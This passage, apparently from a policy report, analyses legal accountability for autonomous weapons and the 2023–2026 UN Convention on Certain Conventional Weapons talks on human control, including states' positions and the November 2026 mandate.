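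*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro 2023) rejects both steps. Commanders can withdraw or limit the use of any weapon, including a rifle, and that does not make the weapon a subordinate. The doctrine applies to a relationship between people, in which the superior can discipline or punish subordinates or hand them over for trial. The superior's liability also depends on a crime by the subordinate, and most war crimes require intent. A soldier with an excuse is an exceptional case, whereas a machine can never form criminal intent. Spadaro has the better argument, because without an underlying crime the doctrine would punish commanders for accidents they could not foresee.

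The problem extends to the soldier who operates the robot. If the robot's autonomy means that the operator neither intended nor knew about an unlawful shot, the operator has committed no crime, and the operator's commander is not liable as a superior either.

This makes it risky to describe robots in the language of command. Hepworth and colleagues expect robots to have "the equivalent of a rank", though they warn against treating robots as human. In their example of how easily this could happen, a software quirk makes a supply vehicle keep following the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers start to think of it as the platoon's dog. A defence lawyer could use the language of command to present a robot's unlawful shot as a subordinate's independent act. For accountability, it is better to describe the robot as a weapon and the commander as the person who used it.

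### What a commander still has to answer for

A commander who sends out a robot in order to kill civilians is directly responsible, just as if the weapon were a rifle. Under the usual standard of the International Criminal Court, a commander who is virtually certain that the robot will kill civilians unlawfully is also directly responsible. Some other rules set a lower standard, such as the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The Red Cross's commentary interprets that word to include recklessness.

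Commanders also remain responsible for their human subordinates. If an operator deliberately uses a robot to shoot prisoners, the commander must try to prevent it or see that the operator is punished. Spadaro uses the duty to prevent crimes to work out what commanders should do when their units have autonomous weapons. They should make sure that operators know how each weapon works, how it may malfunction and how to switch it off. They need to understand it well enough to judge whether they can use it lawfully in a given place, and they should limit where and when it operates and obtain reports on its attacks.

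These duties grow after something goes wrong. Suppose a robot shoots a man who is surrendering, and nobody had reason to expect it. Probably nobody has committed a war crime. But the operator and the commander now know the robot can do this. If they send it out again unchanged and it does the same thing, they will find it much harder to plead ignorance. Spadaro writes that a commander may have to stop using the weapon until engineers have corrected it.

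Most failures of care will not be war crimes. An army can still reprimand or remove an officer for them, although the outcome of the F/A-18 case gives little reason to expect that it will. The state can also be responsible for a breach of the duty to take precautions in attack, even if no individual is guilty.

JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) argues that the law on who bears responsibility has not caught up with autonomous weapons. Spadaro doubts that extending command responsibility would help, and would rather keep a human in enough control to be directly responsible. Hepworth and colleagues want to move away from that requirement, at least where it means live supervision.

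Devitt's directive could help here even if it doesn't cover everything that happens on the mission. It would show what the commander knew about the robot, which risks the commander accepted and who had agreed to be responsible for what. The robot's records would show whether Monday's shot was the first of its kind. A unit that loses or never reads those records can keep treating each wrongful shot as a surprise.

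## International law and the United Nations talks

A commander who sends out a robot keeps the duties that international humanitarian law places on any attacker. Some of those duties depend on facts that can change after the robot is switched on.

Suppose a squad of eight has taken cover behind a low wall. A rifleman is shooting at them from an upstairs window of a house across the road. The squad leader saw a woman and two children go in at noon and has not seen them leave. An uncrewed ground vehicle with a heavy machine gun stands beside the squad. It can fire at a point the leader marks on a tablet. With the leader's permission, it can also fire by itself at anyone in any window of the house whom its software classes as armed.

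The house is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective while the rifleman fights from it. Under the rule of distinction, the squad may attack him, but it may not treat everyone else in the building as a target. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, soldiers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The United States has not joined the protocol, though it accepts the basic rule of distinction.

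"Excessive" has a narrower meaning here than in policing, because proportionality concerns harm to civilians and does not limit how much force the squad uses against the rifleman while he is fighting. The leader has to think about the family because heavy machine-gun bullets can pass through walls and floors. If the family is probably at the back of the ground floor, a few aimed rounds at the upstairs window put them at little risk, but a long burst across the front of the house could kill all three. Whether that would be excessive depends partly on what the squad gains. Stopping a man who is about to kill soldiers in the open counts for more than stopping him once they have reached safety.

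The duty to take precautions includes choosing a method of attack that spares civilians where feasible. A robot gives the squad more feasible options. The leader could drive it up to the ground-floor windows to look for the family, or use it to draw fire while the squad withdraws. A squad with a robot may therefore have to look first where a squad without one could lawfully shoot. If the rifleman is firing only at the robot, killing him protects a machine, which is a weak reason to endanger three civilians.

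| Duty | What the leader can judge before activation | What may change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which windows the robot covers; what its software mistakes for a rifle | The rifleman leaves and one of the children picks up his weapon |
| Proportionality | How far the bullets penetrate; where the family probably is; what the squad gains | The family moves upstairs, or the squad escapes and gains less from the attack |
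| Precautions | The weapon, the number of rounds, the time limit and who watches the screen | Someone reports that more civilians are inside |
| Sparing those out of the fight | Whether the software can recognise surrender at all | The rifleman drops his weapon, waves a cloth or collapses |

The last row is the hardest to settle in advance. The law protects surrendering and badly wounded fighters only while they do nothing hostile and do not try to escape. Suppose one rifleman shows a white cloth at the window while a second opens fire from the next room. The squad may shoot the second man but must spare the first. Software that treats every armed figure as a target cannot make that distinction. On a heat camera, a badly wounded man may also look much like one lying in wait.

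The leader could probably justify ordering a short burst at the marked window. It would be much harder to justify letting the robot fire at any armed figure for the next ten minutes with nobody watching, because the leader cannot know when giving the order who will be at the window several minutes later.

### How the wording changed in Geneva

Diplomats have been debating this kind of advance permission in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft elements of a possible instrument, but they did not settle whether it would be binding.

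By then "meaningful human control" had strong supporters and determined opponents, including the United States, so the group looked for other wording. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group's November 2024 draft would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The 2025 drafts put the word "judgement" before "control".

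States could agree on the phrase "context-appropriate" while disagreeing about its meaning. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether the phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before a weapon selects its target. That December he moved it from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. States that deny the need for new obligations had reason to dislike the move.

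In March 2026 the American delegation reportedly suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. By the final session in September, the chair was proposing "control and human judgment", and the group adopted that order. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the argument. Israel welcomed the new order because it thought "human judgment and control" suggested continuous supervision. Pakistan objected that people take control measures just as they make judgements, and that "control" without "human" before it might imply that a machine could control itself.

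The more important dispute was about the draft's next sentence, which allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would be lawful. Norway feared that a determination before activation would then always be enough, although the law requires constant care and a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan warned that a state could satisfy the paragraph by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, whether or not it could restrain the weapon afterwards.

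Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and that it contradicted the idea of autonomy. Norway answered that it was not asking for constant control, only that people be able to apply their judgement to the weapon at any point where the law requires one.

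Norway's reading suits the example of the house better. When the white cloth appears, the law requires a new judgement, and a squad leader who cannot stop the gun cannot act on that judgement. Singapore's example is a fair objection to a single rule for every weapon, but it concerns incoming missiles, not a house with a family inside. Pakistan was also right to object to the American word "care", because a leader can prepare an attack with great care and still have no means of stopping it.

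### Limits, intervention and training

After these general sentences, the September draft listed limits that armies could set on the types of target and on the time, area and scale of the weapon's operation. Like the American directive, the draft set no maximum time or area, as the Red Cross pointed out. A commander could therefore comply with limits too wide to help the family in the house.

An earlier version had also limited how many times the weapon could attack. Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted this limit restored. Norway called it a practical way to keep results in line with what the commander intended, because the weapon would need new permission after a set number of attacks. This measure would have helped the squad most, because if the robot had to stop after one burst, the leader would have to look at the window again before the next.

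Pakistan's delegate included the ability to deactivate a weapon among the measures that only people can take. The draft also restricted the changes a weapon could make to its own mission without a person's authorisation, so a robot could not extend its fire from one house to the next by itself. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would break the law. At a preparatory meeting a week after the group finished, France listed limits on such changes among the subjects missing from the final report, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

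The group's 2023 report listed training and instructions for operators among the measures states should take when necessary, and later drafts added steps to reduce automation bias. Armenia welcomed safeguards on "reliability and bias" in the draft of 3 September. A requirement to measure how many of a system's wrong proposals operators refuse would be more useful than a training requirement, which an army can satisfy with a classroom lesson.

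States also disagreed about whether the measures were duties. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turned safeguards into options. The Red Cross considered all the measures necessary, although their details would vary. Israel saw them as examples of tools an army might use "where appropriate", and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The chair's wording did not specify whether the measures were mandatory or optional, which Norway praised as "quite clever".

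Before the last day, the chair removed a paragraph under which states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in the smallest quantity needed for training and countermeasures. The paragraph had appeared in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties states already had.

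### The last night of the expert group

On 4 September, opposition from the United States and Russia still put an agreement in doubt, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The group adopted its report that night, but only after more cuts.

The Washington Post later reconstructed the cuts from documents and the accounts of three people with knowledge of the talks. American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively over the final 15 hours and removed a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). They also got the group to drop a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency,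 reports that a reference to ethical considerations was also removed. According to its summary of the Post's report, the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

There was a legal argument for some of these deletions. The chair had acknowledged the day before that some delegations did not regard certain terms in the draft as agreed terms of humanitarian law, and "predictable" and "reliable" were presumably among them. The final report instead requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That is still useful, but a robot that behaves erratically near windows could meet this requirement if the squad leader understands that it does.

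Losing the review of targets is more serious for a mixed unit. In the squad's case, a person would have reviewed the software's classification of a figure as armed before the shot. Xinhua notes that the Pentagon's own directive contains provisions similar to several of the deleted ones. The United States therefore seems to have objected at least partly to accepting them internationally.

The adopted report is not binding. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the adoption that even the report's "must" sentences created no new obligations. Austria said afterwards that the result was well below its expectations, while the United States praised "tremendous progress" on the human role. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), regretted that the report did not reflect everything the group had achieved but judged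 it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### What the main parties want, and why

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the expert group that people must control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but it does not claim that the law always requires direct control over the weapon. It reasons that existing rules require people to anticipate, direct and limit those effects, and it therefore wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and for a rule that the rest may target only objects that are military by nature.

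A tank remains a military objective because of its nature, whereas the house is one only because of how the rifleman is using it and may stop being one when he leaves. Under the Red Cross's rules, the robot could not choose to fire at the rifleman or the house by itself, but the squad leader could still mark the window and order it to shoot. The case for these rules is strong in a firefight among houses, because nearly all the facts that can change there concern people and what they are doing. But the rules would also leave a robot that had lost its link unable to defend its unit against infantry.

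Seven states have led the push for a treaty: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way and weaken it. It also thinks that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate will not resolve the remaining disputes. Panama adds that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible when an attack breaks the law. This is a persuasive reason for rules, but the debate over command responsibility suggests that a treaty could still leave some wrongful deaths for which no one is guilty.

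The United States favours voluntary norms. Its delegation argued in September that experts still had to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when an army should review a modified weapon. It proposed that states exchange information about their practice, and warned that any instrument would need several years of detailed legal and technical work. This concern is reasonable because the technology is changing fast. But armies are already using armed robots, and voluntary exchanges would not oblige them to reveal how often their operators fail to stop a wrong shot.

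Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It holds that existing law is sufficient and that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. Its delegate called human control an important element of compliance with the law, then said that states should decide what forms and methods of control to use. Under that approach, an army that requires a person to approve every shot and an army that only requires a person to switch the robot on could both claim to have human control.

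China's position is less clear. In September it supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, it had distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones, describing the unacceptable ones as lethal, free of human intervention throughout a task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their functions beyond human expectations. If a weapon needs all five features to count as unacceptable, a ban on this basis would prohibit almost nothing an army would want, and would allow a robot that fights beside soldiers as long as it had a stop button.

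### The mandate of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's report. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had proposed negotiations with 15 days of meetings in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. The seven states wanted a draft in 2027. At the end of October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution, which Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for controls.

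The conference ended on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist reports that the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented anything stronger.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed and openly critical account of the last night of the talks. Under the text on the screen at about two in the morning, states were to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Supporters of a treaty had already given up the requirement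 that the result be a protocol.

Assessments of the outcome differ. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called it a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026) summarized the result in the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

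The Swiss view has merit, because the previous mandate was only for "a set of elements" and the new one is for an instrument. But the group must still decide by consensus, so the states that removed the review of targets in September can keep it out of the new text too. The parties differ in tone mostly because they had hoped for different things.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the number of supporters in its title, although Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned in September that moving the talks could deepen divisions. A treaty without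 the major military powers would bind its members' squads and might put pressure on other states, but it would not apply to many of the armies now building these robots.

### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed artificial intelligence in Shenzhen the same month. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account of the meeting, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

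The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

Even a written rule that humans must be "involved" in the decision to fire would leave most of the dispute open. The word would cover both a squad leader who marks the window and orders one burst and an officer who switched the robot on that morning and has not looked at the screen since.
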